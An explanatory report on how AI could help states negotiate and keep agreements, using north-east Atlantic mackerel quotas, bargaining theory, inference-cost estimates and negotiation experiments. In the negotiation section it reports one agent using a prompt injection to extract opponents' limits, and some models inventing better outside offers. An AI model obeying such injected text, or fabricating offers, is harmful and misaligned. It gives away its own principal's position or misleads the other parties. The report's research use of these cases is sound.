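# Technical enablers for AI-supported coordination between states

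## What would AI do in agreements between states?

AI-supported coordination between states is the use of AI systems to help governments reach agreements and keep them. Governments make agreements about fishing, tariffs, weapons and emissions, but no higher authority can enforce them. Researchers and writers have proposed that AI do part of the work by searching for terms that every side can accept, handling secrets that the parties won't show each other, monitoring what the parties do afterwards, and carrying out what they promised. Only some of the technology for this exists.

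Mackerel fishing in the north-east Atlantic is a small example of states failing to reach an agreement that would benefit them all. Fleets from the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Greenland and Russia fish the same stock. Each year the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, advises how much they should catch in total. For 2026 it advised just over 174,000 tonnes (Jonassen, 2026, *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*). Russia set its own quota at 67,548 tonnes. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) puts that at 22.5 percent of the total allowable catch, which implies a total of about 300,000 tonnes, well above what ICES advised.

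A shared limit at the advised level should leave every fleet a healthier stock to fish in later years. But a fleet that holds back on its own mostly leaves fish for the others, so each has a reason to take more. At the end of September 2026, ICES doubled its advised mackerel catch to just under 352,000 tonnes for 2027, because the spawning stock had risen above the precautionary limit. *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) describes the same advice as an 11 percent cut. The two accounts can both be right if the cut is measured against the fleets' actual catch, which would then be around 395,000 tonnes a year, more than double the advised catch for 2026. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) reports that British fishermen and processors welcomed the higher figure and continued to urge a wider international agreement. European supermarkets also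 want a long-term solution, according to *Retailers Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing* (Sturgeon, 2026).

### Why states miss deals that would help them all

Part of the trouble is the cost of finding partners, settling terms, and checking and enforcing a deal, which economists call transaction costs. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Whichever cared more would pay the other, and both would be better off. The Coase theorem, as later economists named the idea, assumes rational parties, no legal bar to bargaining and no transaction costs. Coase meant it as a benchmark. Real bargaining takes time and money, so many deals that would benefit both sides never happen.

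Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, applied this kind of reasoning to governments. He compared world politics to a failing market, where parties can act sensibly and still miss agreements that would benefit them all. This happens because states have no authoritative legal framework, face pervasive uncertainty, and incur transaction costs on every deal, including the cost of information. Keohane used this to explain why states build international regimes, which are standing sets of rules and procedures such as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. A regime takes effort to set up, but afterwards its members need not start from nothing each time they want to lower a tariff. In Keohane's account, regimes supply information and reduce transaction costs, which is roughly what people now hope AI will do. The mackerel case shows how such costs could arise, since seven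 parties form 21 pairs, and any pair may want to trade quota for access to waters or for something unrelated to fish.

Easier bargaining would not be enough, because the parties also have private information, such as the worst deal each would accept, and have reason to hide or misstate it. The standard treatment of this problem is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), which examines why rational states ever fight. War harms both sides, so they could in principle avoid that harm by agreeing beforehand on an outcome similar to the one fighting would produce.

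Fearon's example has two players who must divide $100. They can also go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50 percent chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives both of them more than $30 beats fighting, and in whole dollars these splits run from $31 for one player and $69 for the other to the reverse. More generally, let state A win with probability *p*, and let the war cost the two states *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured as shares of what is at stake. Both then prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, so it exists whenever war costs anything. (Fearon assumes that the states do not like gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the thing in dispute, if necessary with side payments.)

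Private information can still produce a war. Suppose we change the numbers so that A does not know whether fighting would cost B $20 or $5. B will settle for $30 in the first case but hold out for $45 in the second. An offer of $45 will be accepted in either case and leaves A with $55. An offer of $30 leaves A with $70 if B accepts, and with a war worth $30 to A if B refuses. The low offer is better for A on average if A thinks there is more than a 62.5 percent chance that fighting would cost B $20. It is then rational for A to make the low offer, even though doing so will sometimes lead to war.

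A has little reason to believe what B says about how much a war would hurt it, because A knows that B would say the same thing whether or not it dreaded war. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning changed few minds in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state has to do something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops, which can itself start the war.

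Revealing the facts can also be dangerous. Before the war of 1904, most Russian leaders were confident of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. Fearon argues that it could not use this intelligence to persuade Russia to compromise, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. A trusted intermediary that could examine such secrets and report only a conclusion would have been very useful to both governments.

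That leaves the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it later. This can happen even when both sides have complete information. If whoever attacks first in the $100 example has a 75 percent chance of winning, a surprise attack is worth 75 − 20 = $55 to either side, and no split of $100 gives both of them $55. Both would still do better with an even split than with an actual war, but each has to worry that the other will attack first. Fearon doubted that the problem often takes this extreme form. Leaders did not reason quite this way even in 1914, and he thought that first-strike advantages mostly do harm by narrowing the range of workable deals, which makes every other obstacle worse.

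Shifts in power seem to matter more. Suppose a territory yields 100 a year and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that. State A would have a 40 percent chance of winning a war this year, but a 70 percent chance from next year on. If B fights now, it can expect 48 a year (60 percent of 80). If B waits, A will be able to insist on 56 (70 percent of 80), which leaves B with 44. Both would gain from a promise by A to take only 50 a year forever, but next year A will have every reason to demand more, and B can foresee this. Even if A hands over the entire yield of the first year, a sufficiently patient B does better to fight. As Fearon points out, B may have reason to fight even if it doesn't fear an attack, because it would have to accept a worse peace once A is stronger.

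Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts of power lie behind several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately. In his model, very patient states fight if the shift in the probability of victory, multiplied by the share of value that survives a war, exceeds the share that the war destroys. For example, if the probability shifts by 0.3 and war destroys 0.2 of the value, the states fight because 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2.

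Powell also gives a reason not to expect too much from better information. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, even though the two sides usually know each other's strength quite well after a few years of fighting. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain about what Hitler wanted. AI that finds terms or shares facts can help with transaction costs and private information, but it does not by itself address the risk that a party will later want to leave the agreement.

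The same reasoning applies without an actual war. For mackerel, the equivalent of war is everybody fishing at will. Each government knows the smallest share it would accept and has reason to name a larger one. If the fish move into one country's waters, that country, like A, cannot easily promise not to ask for more later.

### What AI would do at each stage

The fullest description of the proposed tools comes from Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI. Its series *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) covers AI tools for reasoning and cooperation. The part relevant to agreements is *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*.

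States first have to find terms they can agree on. In Forethought's design, each party has a delegate, an AI system that negotiates for that party alone. The delegate reads the documents, asks its own side about anything it is unsure of, and returns with a proposal and an explanation of what it would take to get more. A mediator, an AI system that serves all the parties, proposes terms to them. In a negotiation over mackerel fishing, the mediator could try out a very large number of combinations of shares, seasons and access rights, whereas human delegations manage a few per session.

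The parties also have to share facts, and the mediator is meant to hear in confidence what no government would tell a rival. For example, it might learn the smallest quota each party would accept and reveal only whether a deal exists. Forethought concedes that this would not make every party honest. Known impossibility results imply that a party will sometimes gain by misleading even a perfectly discreet mediator, unless the parties are willing to give up many good deals. The hope is to make such lies rarely worthwhile, or at least hard to plan.

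Once an agreement is in force, it needs monitoring and verification. Monitoring is collecting data on what the parties do, such as the positions of their ships and the weight of fish they land. Verification is judging from that data whether a party has kept its obligations. A state can be good at one and poor at the other. For example, it may have a complete record of a ship's movements without knowing how much mackerel was in the hold. AI can help with monitoring by processing more data than human analysts can. For verification, Forethought proposes a more ambitious use of AI, in which two parties jointly appoint an AI auditor. They agree on the questions, and the auditor then goes through all of one party's records, asks for whatever seems to be missing, and writes a report for both. The report answers the questions and states how far the auditor is satisfied that nobody restricted its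 access or tried to deceive it. Afterwards the operator deletes the data.

Execution means carrying out what an agreement prescribes, such as deducting last year's excess catch from this year's quota or paying out a deposit. Forethought would have AI adjudicators settle disputes over contracts and, where possible, release or withhold the money automatically.

Enforcement, which means making a party comply or face a penalty against its will, is harder. In the mackerel dispute, for example, measures of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission that cap Russian catches in international waters at 1,495 tonnes came into force on 28 August 2026. The Brussels Times reports that vessels of other member countries may no longer refuel boats that carry more than this, or take fish from them at sea. The EU, the United Kingdom and Iceland also decided to close their ports to such boats, according to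 Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). The pressure comes from control over ports and fuel. An AI system could detect that a boat had exceeded the limit and send out the notice that closes the port, but whoever controls the port must be willing to close it.

### Who proposes this, and for whom

Legal scholars wrote about this subject before the current wave of AI agents. Around 2020, Ashley Deeks wrote about how government lawyers might use machine learning to prepare and negotiate treaties, and Matthijs Maas wrote about how AI might change the way international law is made and enforced. Most of the newer writing comes from economists and people close to the AI industry, and is about markets or domestic politics. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to lower the costs of search, communication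 and contracting for consumers. They also expect new problems, such as congestion when everyone's agent can send offers for almost nothing, and they leave the net effect open.

The best-known statement of the optimistic case is *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* by Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote it in a personal capacity. Krier imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and constantly bargains for them. A delivery company would pay a small fee to the residents of a street who mind its lorry's fumes, or use another route. A developer would have to find out how much to pay the neighbours to accept an ugly building. Bargains that cost $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies. Krier mentions disputes between states once, as something these methods might "perhaps one day" help with.

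Krier takes for granted settled rights and a court to enforce bargains, and both are missing between states. Bargaining has to start from an agreed view of who holds which right, such as the right to pollute or the right to clean air, and Krier leaves this to existing law and democratic politics. With mackerel, the parties disagree about the size of each one's rightful share. Krier also relies on the state to make the lorry company pay if it refuses the fee, and he calls this role non-negotiable. When the state itself is a party, he notes, a ruler can always break a bargain later because nobody stands above the ruler to enforce it, which is the commitment problem again. His answer is that open records and automated audits would make cheating more politically damaging. That may be true in a country with voters and newspapers, but it is much less clear what consequences a foreign government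 would face.

Forethought says more about what is feasible. It lists six tools, roughly in order of how achievable they are with present technology.

| Tool | What it would do | Difficulties that Forethought names |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Interview the members of a group and draft positions they can live with | Users who lie to the system or manipulate it |
| Automated negotiation | Let delegates and a mediator work out a deal | Security for high stakes; delegates that truly serve their principals |
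| Easy arbitration | Settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Conflicting evidence about real events; proof of neutrality |
| Background networking | Find people or groups who would gain from a deal | Sensitive data, which invites surveillance if open and collusion if closed |
| Structured transparency | Compare an institution's public claims with its internal records | Very high reliability; legal access to the records |
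| Confidential monitoring and verification | Check compliance without exposing secrets | Parties that falsify data; hardware that both sides can trust |

The ranking is discouraging for diplomacy because Forethought identifies monitoring as the bottleneck in international coordination, and confidential monitoring comes last. The early uses Forethought suggests for confidential monitoring are legal, financial and supply-chain audits, where mistakes cost money and courts can intervene. It also expects diplomats to adopt all of these tools more slowly than businesses do. The ranking may soon be out of date, since models have improved a great deal even within 2026, but better models help most with the upper rows. The difficulties in the last row come as much from chips, sensors and falsified records as from the model's limitations.

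### The technical conditions

For AI to do this work between states, seven conditions have to hold.

- **Cheap inference:** running a trained model, which engineers call inference, has to cost little enough that governments can apply it to every draft, clause and stream of data that officials have no time for.
- **Competent negotiation:** delegates and mediators have to find better terms than diplomats would find without them, and a delegate must not give away its own side's interests.
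- **Confidential computation:** states need a way to let a program work on their secrets without any person or rival seeing them, and one route to this, general computation on encrypted data, is not yet practical for many uses according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the plan of a British research programme.
- **Sensing coverage:** satellites, ship trackers and other sensors have to record the conduct that a treaty regulates, because a model cannot judge what nobody has measured.
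- **Checks on computing:** if the agreement is about AI itself, each state needs some means of finding out what the other's data centres are doing.
- **Self-executing terms:** software can carry out an agreement only if the terms are precise, the parties accept a common source for the facts, and the software controls something of value.
- **A system that rivals both trust:** each government has to believe that the shared AI does not favour the other side, and that the program now running is the one its own experts inspected.

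## How cheap does running AI have to be?

Developers sell inference by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than an English word. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its most capable generally available model. Other models cost far less. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected the prices of 318 models in March 2026 and found input prices as low as one cent per million tokens.

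At these prices, most of the work a delegate or mediator would do is already affordable. The exceptions depend largely on whether a task needs the best available model or only a competent one, because their prices have moved in opposite directions.

### Competent models get cheaper while the best get dearer

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured both trends in *The Price of Progress*. They took token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tracks AI models, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice questions in PhD-level science), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering). This gives the price of running a model on the whole benchmark, which is more informative than the price per token because newer models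 often cost less per token but use many more tokens to reach an answer.

They then fitted the equation log(*P*) = *a* + *b* · log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) + *c* · *t*, where *P* is the price of running the benchmark, *s* is the model's score and *t* is time. The coefficient *c* shows how fast the price of a given score changes over time. Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a sensible buyer would ignore it. The price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME, which they round to between 5- and 10-fold. For software engineering they had only 13 data points, and the 90 percent confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost half. Better algorithms account for about a threefold fall each year, and cheaper hardware and stronger competition account for the rest.

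Over the same period, the price of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. This estimate is less certain, because each benchmark had only five to seven record-holders. The price rose because the amount of inference needed to set a record grew faster than inference got cheaper. If inference gets 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the record costs 10 times more than before. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

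A more recent report for the research group Epoch AI, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), finds an even steeper fall. The price of a fixed level of performance has dropped by 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats the report's most striking example. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond with o3 cost about $0.30 per question. By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall in under 18 months. At the average rate, the price would have fallen less than 50-fold, so the example is unusually favourable. Prices seem to fall fastest for scores that were hard to reach. Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold annual fall among the models with the highest GPQA scores and only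 a 1.7-fold fall among those with the lowest.

Governments probably shouldn't count on the full decline. Many cheap models are distilled, meaning that developers train a small model to imitate the output of a large one. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), heavily distilled models seem to be more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so benchmark prices may exaggerate the saving. None of the benchmarks in these studies tests negotiation. A small model that matches o3 on science questions might still fail to keep track of earlier concessions in a long negotiation.

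Estimates of the underlying trend also differ by an order of magnitude between sources, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Du found that list prices, not adjusted for quality, halve about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models, though the statistical fit is poor. Prices for the most expensive class showed no clear decline.

### A negotiation between every pair of states

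If AI delegates negotiated between every pair of the United Nations' 193 members, they would use about 930 billion tokens in total. This estimate assumes that each of the 193 × 192 / 2 = 18,528 pairs negotiates over 100 issues, that each issue takes 50 rounds of offers, and that the two delegates together use 10,000 tokens a round for reading, reasoning and writing. Each pair would then use 50 million tokens.

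That costs roughly $0.9 million at $1 per million tokens and $9 million at $10. With Claude Fable 5.2 it would cost between $7 million and $37 million, depending on the mix of input and output tokens. At the $1 and $10 prices, a single issue between two states costs between 50 cents and $5, so Krier's hope of bargains that cost pennies is not far-fetched in terms of computing costs. At $10 per million tokens, the 21 pairs in the mackerel dispute could work through 100 issues each for about $10,000.

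A model also needs the earlier rounds as input to each new one. If it rereads everything on an issue before each round, it reads about 12 million more tokens per issue, or about 23 trillion across all pairs. At Fable's normal input price, this would add about $180 million. But developers store the model's processing of text it has already read, and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens to reuse it. This reduces the extra cost to about $4.5 million. A badly designed system could easily cost ten times as much as a good one.

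Human negotiation is expensive by comparison. If each of the 193 states sends five people to a two-week conference, and pay, travel and lodging come to $500 a day per person, the conference costs $6.8 million. The delegations could get through only a tiny part of the 1.85 million issues in the example. Governments would not save all of that money by using AI, since ministers would still want people who understand the deal and can defend it at home. But AI would let governments explore bargains that nobody has time for now.

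The world also has enough chips for this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that if they all ran a large open model, they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on how much text the model has to take into account. At those speeds, they could write all 930 billion tokens in between 46 seconds and 31 minutes. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, about 65 times as many as the example needs.

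At $10 per million tokens, a tenfold error in these assumptions would raise the price of inference for talks on 100 issues from $500 to $5,000 per pair of states. Even at that price, inference is no longer a real obstacle to ordinary bilateral bargaining, though protecting the delegates' secrets from whoever owns the computers would add to the cost.

### Where cost still matters

Many agreements need more than two parties, and the number of possible coalitions grows much faster than the number of pairs. Among *n* states there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> − *n* − 1 possible coalitions with at least two members. The table shows the total cost of holding one 50-round negotiation on a single issue for every possible coalition, assuming 10,000 tokens a round and $1 per million tokens. Each negotiation then costs 50 cents.

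| Number of states | Possible coalitions | Cost of trying them all |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (the mackerel parties) | 120 | $60 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about $520,000 |
| 27 (the members of the EU) | about 134 million | about $67 million |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about $550 billion |
| 193 | about 10<sup>58</sup> | more than 10<sup>57</sup> dollars |

Cheaper inference barely helps with the lower rows, because each additional state doubles the number of coalitions. If the price falls 13-fold, the same budget covers only three or four more states. A mediator for a global treaty can never try every coalition, however cheap tokens become.

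An AI mediator does not have to evaluate every possible coalition. Human negotiators narrow the options by working in blocs, starting with a few important states, and ignoring groupings that make no political sense, and a mediator could do the same far more thoroughly. But there would then be no guarantee that the coalition it recommends is the best one. A state that dislikes the outcome could always suspect that the mediator overlooked a better coalition, or that whoever chose the shortcuts favored certain outcomes.

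Monitoring, by contrast, is expensive because it never ends. An AI system that checked 10,000 fishing boats every ten minutes to see whether their movements fit their permits would make about 526 million checks a year. If each check cost as much as answering a science question with o3 did in early 2025, the annual bill would be $158 million. At the price that Luna reached 18 months later, it would be about $210,000.

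Price declines therefore matter a great deal for this kind of work, which usually doesn't need the strongest model, and they may determine whether a small fisheries agency can afford it at all. Simple software can also lower costs by screening the data first and sending only unusual cases to a larger model. But images and video take more tokens than a list of vessel positions, and a state that uses AI to disguise its catches may force inspectors to pay for stronger models.

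AI delegates are the hardest case because they compete. If a trade agreement is worth $10 billion and a stronger delegate could shift 1 percent of that towards its own side, each government should be willing to pay up to $100 million for one. If both buy one, their advantages may roughly cancel out, and each will have spent a lot for little gain. States already have this problem with lawyers and lobbyists, but the price of the best AI could rise much faster than legal fees.

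At Fable's output price, one state's talks with all 192 others would cost at most about $384,000, not counting the cost of rereading earlier rounds. If the price of using the best model rose threefold a year, the same talks would cost $3.5 million after two years. If it rose 18-fold a year, they would cost $124 million, but the 18-fold rate comes from too few models to extrapolate very far. Anthropic, however, has cut its token prices, from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1 to $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2.

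A lower token price does not limit how much a state can spend, though. The company reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of a model that each work on part of a task. A rich government could have them rehearse the talks a thousand times against imitations of the other side, which a poor government could not afford. Gundlach and colleagues warn more generally that if the trend continues, access to the best models may concentrate among users with large budgets.

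A shared mediator need not set off such a race, since it serves every party and they can share the cost. Nor need translating drafts, finding contradictions between treaties or summarising a thousand pages of submissions, because governments only need this work done to a certain standard, and the price of meeting any given standard keeps falling.

### Who owns the computers

Supply is growing fast. Li's November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips have improved more at running agents than in raw speed. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the computing hardware produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents that use today's most capable models.

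In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the number the world's chips could produce was growing 3.4-fold, although it called the demand figures highly uncertain. It expected a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users to smaller ones. Governments need so few tokens for diplomacy that they should be able to get them, but they may have to outbid companies for access to the most capable models.

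Most of that capacity is in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there, about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, and the remaining 18 percent or so in the rest of the world. The gap between the United States and China seems to be widening. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share of newly acquired computing power at 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

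These shares do not show exactly who can use the machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many are available remotely through cloud services, so a ministry in Nairobi can rent computing capacity in Virginia. A data centre at home does not guarantee control either. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between where an activity takes place and where the company behind it has its headquarters, and argue that neither by itself establishes government control.

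Still, most states that want one of the strongest delegates would have to rent it from a company in another country, which may well be a party to the talks. That country's government might order the company to cut off the service or hand over the delegate's data. Even without such an order, Anthropic by default requires customers of its Fable models to let it retain their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. That data would include the delegate's instructions, which would state the worst deal its government is prepared to accept, and few governments would want a foreign company to hold them for a month. Anthropic's product page also records a period when customers lost access to Claude Fable 5. A similar interruption in the last week of a negotiation would be a serious problem.

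A state that cannot accept this could run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on a small amount of its own hardware. Based on figures in Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips can generate about 400,000 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model when the article appeared. At that rate, it would produce the 9.6 billion tokens for one state's talks with all 192 others in about seven hours. If the model had to keep a very long record in its context throughout, the work would take about 11 days.

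So even a small state could run its own delegate, provided it can buy the chips, which American export controls prevent some states from doing. Its delegate would be somewhat behind the best. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity, and the lag in negotiation could be shorter or longer. How much a state would lose from such a lag depends on how much a stronger delegate can win from a weaker one.

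## How well can AI negotiate and mediate?

AI agents can already bargain competently over ordinary goods, and a stronger model gets noticeably better terms than a weaker one. There is much less evidence about negotiations that resemble treaty talks. Most of it comes from simulations, often with small models that are now outdated, and the few trials with working diplomats have measured very little.

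### What a weaker delegate costs

The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first spent less than ten minutes asking each person what they wanted to sell or buy, and at what price. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later exchanged the goods in person.

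Anthropic ran this market four times with the same people, though only one run counted. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The same broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, Opus on average got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost the person it represented roughly 12 or 13 percent per deal. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

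The people with the weaker delegate mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred Opus's result and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance. Although a government would examine a treaty more carefully than these people examined their small sales, it might find it even harder to tell that its delegate had done badly, because used bicycles have a going price and nobody knows the going price of mackerel quota in exchange for port access.

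The 12 percent figure doesn't carry over to treaties, because the participants were friendly colleagues trading things they wanted to get rid of. Haiku was also a smaller model rather than an older one, so the result does not show what a state would lose by running an open model that is half a year behind.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference in Project Deal. Instructions mattered more in an MIT competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the instructions. Every agent negotiated with every other over a chair, a lease and a job, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. This let the researchers detect effects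 too small to see among Project Deal's 69 participants. Many contestants had also designed methods of preparation, not just set a tone.

Warm, friendly agents did well mainly because they reached more deals, though they got less from each deal than other agents did. Dominant agents got more for themselves from each deal but created less total value for the two sides. Friendliness should therefore help most where talks often end without a deal, as they do over mackerel.

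Before each negotiation, the best all-round agent wrote out its goals in order of priority, set the price at which it would walk away, and considered what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal 81 percent of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and the 93rd for the value it kept. Its counterparts also liked dealing with it.

The agent that kept the most value for itself did so by hacking its opponents. Its author had included a prompt injection, which is text that the other side's model mistakes for an instruction. This made opposing agents reveal what they were prepared to offer, and the agent then pressured them whenever they proposed less. Its counterparts rated it among the worst 4 percent to deal with, but only after they had revealed this information. Newer models are probably harder to trick, but a foreign intelligence service would also try harder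 than these contestants, whose prizes were an online course and a conference ticket. A government could protect itself by not telling its AI delegate the worst deal it would accept. The delegate would then have to ask for permission more often, and might turn down deals that its government would have liked.

AI delegates can also embarrass their own side. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared four small OpenAI models with human bargainers and found that some of the models, especially GPT-o4-mini, invented better offers from elsewhere. A diplomat whose delegate had done this would have trouble being believed in the next negotiation. The models also made much less effort than the humans to find out what the other side cared about. Active listening and probing questions made up 30 percent of the human strategies and less than 5 percent of any model's.

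When each side chooses its own AI delegate, both can end up worse off. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) gives an example with invented payoffs. Two parties each choose between an expensive model and a cheap one, and party 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices and improves its bargaining position. A better model makes the deal more valuable, but the party using it pays the whole cost and gets only part of the gain. If both use expensive models and party 2 does without the tool, they earn 3.91 and 4.23. But each does better with a cheap model whatever the other chooses, and party 2 does better with the tool, so they end up with 3.90 each.

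The parties in this example spend too little on AI, but in an arms race between delegates they would spend too much. The outcome depends largely on whether a better delegate increases the total gains from a deal or only shifts them between the parties. Madmon and Tennenholtz point out that a platform could forbid the tool, which would raise the combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47. States have no such platform, and party 2 would have a small reason to object because its own payoff would fall to 3.85.

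### From two parties to many

Most tests involve two parties, whereas many treaties involve dozens. Imas and Krishnan examined how well AI agents barter as their group grows. Each agent starts with one good, wants a different one, and can take one action per round to try to get it. This works in very small groups, but with 8 to 12 agents the success rate is below 50 percent.

Barter is difficult because the owner of what you want rarely wants what you have. Suppose Norway can offer quota and wants access to Icelandic waters, Iceland can offer access and wants a lower EU tariff, and the EU can lower the tariff and wants quota. No two of them can trade, but a three-way swap would satisfy all three. Imas and Krishnan tried adding a central planner, which helped slightly, and then let the agents issue IOUs, which didn't help much either. When they set up an exchange where agents could buy and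 sell for money, the success rate rose to 100 percent.

The mackerel negotiations have seven parties, which is close to the number at which barter among the agents broke down. States sometimes sell fishing access for money, but they couldn't openly put a price on much of what they trade, such as support for a candidate in an international body. An ordinary matching program could solve the barter puzzle almost instantly if every agent honestly listed what it had and what it wanted. The agents failed because they tried to find the trades by talking. It would make more sense to leave the search for trades to conventional software and use language models to find out what each party wants.

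Speed can also distort the outcome. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents search for restaurants and contractors on behalf of customers, and other agents represent the businesses. The best models came close to the optimal result only when the search function worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. Between states, this tendency would reward whichever delegate made the first proposal. Revealing all offers at the same time should remove most of that advantage.

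In *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) interviewed frontline negotiators and concluded that large agreements usually grow out of many small binding deals, each of which changes what is still possible. They built a game that works this way, with some versions based on position papers from a climate negotiation exercise, and tested several planning and learning methods on it, none of them language models. One planner optimized only for immediate gains, another avoided commitments that might help complete an unfavorable outcome, and a third accepted early losses to secure lasting progress.

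No method was best in every version. For example, if a catch limit works only once all seven fleets have joined, a planner that looks only at immediate gains finds no benefit in joining first. The same planner does fine when each additional pledge does some good by itself. Unlike diplomats, the players in these games also knew exactly what everyone else wanted.

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of treaty talks. It simulates six countries that negotiate tariffs and trade shares once a year for five years. Software checks each signed deal, applies it, and works out how much the exporters can deliver. It then calculates an Economic Health Index from growth, inflation, unemployment, the trade balance and how far each country has met its trade targets. All the AI agents use GPT-4o-mini.

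| Type of agent | Proposals accepted | Trade targets met | Economic Health Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 9.2% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 28.4% | 46.9 |
| Language model | 75% | 43.6% | 57.1 |
| Language model with a memory of the current talks | 80% | 54.8% | 60.2 |
| Language model that also plans, profiles its opponents and learns from how deals turn out | 85% | 71.3% | 68.8 |

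The agreement rate and the index rank the five agents in the same order, so Kong and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the agreement rate is a poor guide to what the agreements are worth. But the gaps between agents differ greatly between the two measures. Moving from fixed rules to a plain language model raises the agreement rate by 40 points and the index by about 10, while the last step in the table raises the agreement rate by only 5 points and the index by almost 9.

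Some deals had no effect because the parties spoke warmly about market access but never agreed on terms that the software could apply. Others were valid, but the buyers together had asked for more than the exporter could produce. Human diplomats also make both mistakes, and an AI delegate that reaches agreements quickly could make them more often.

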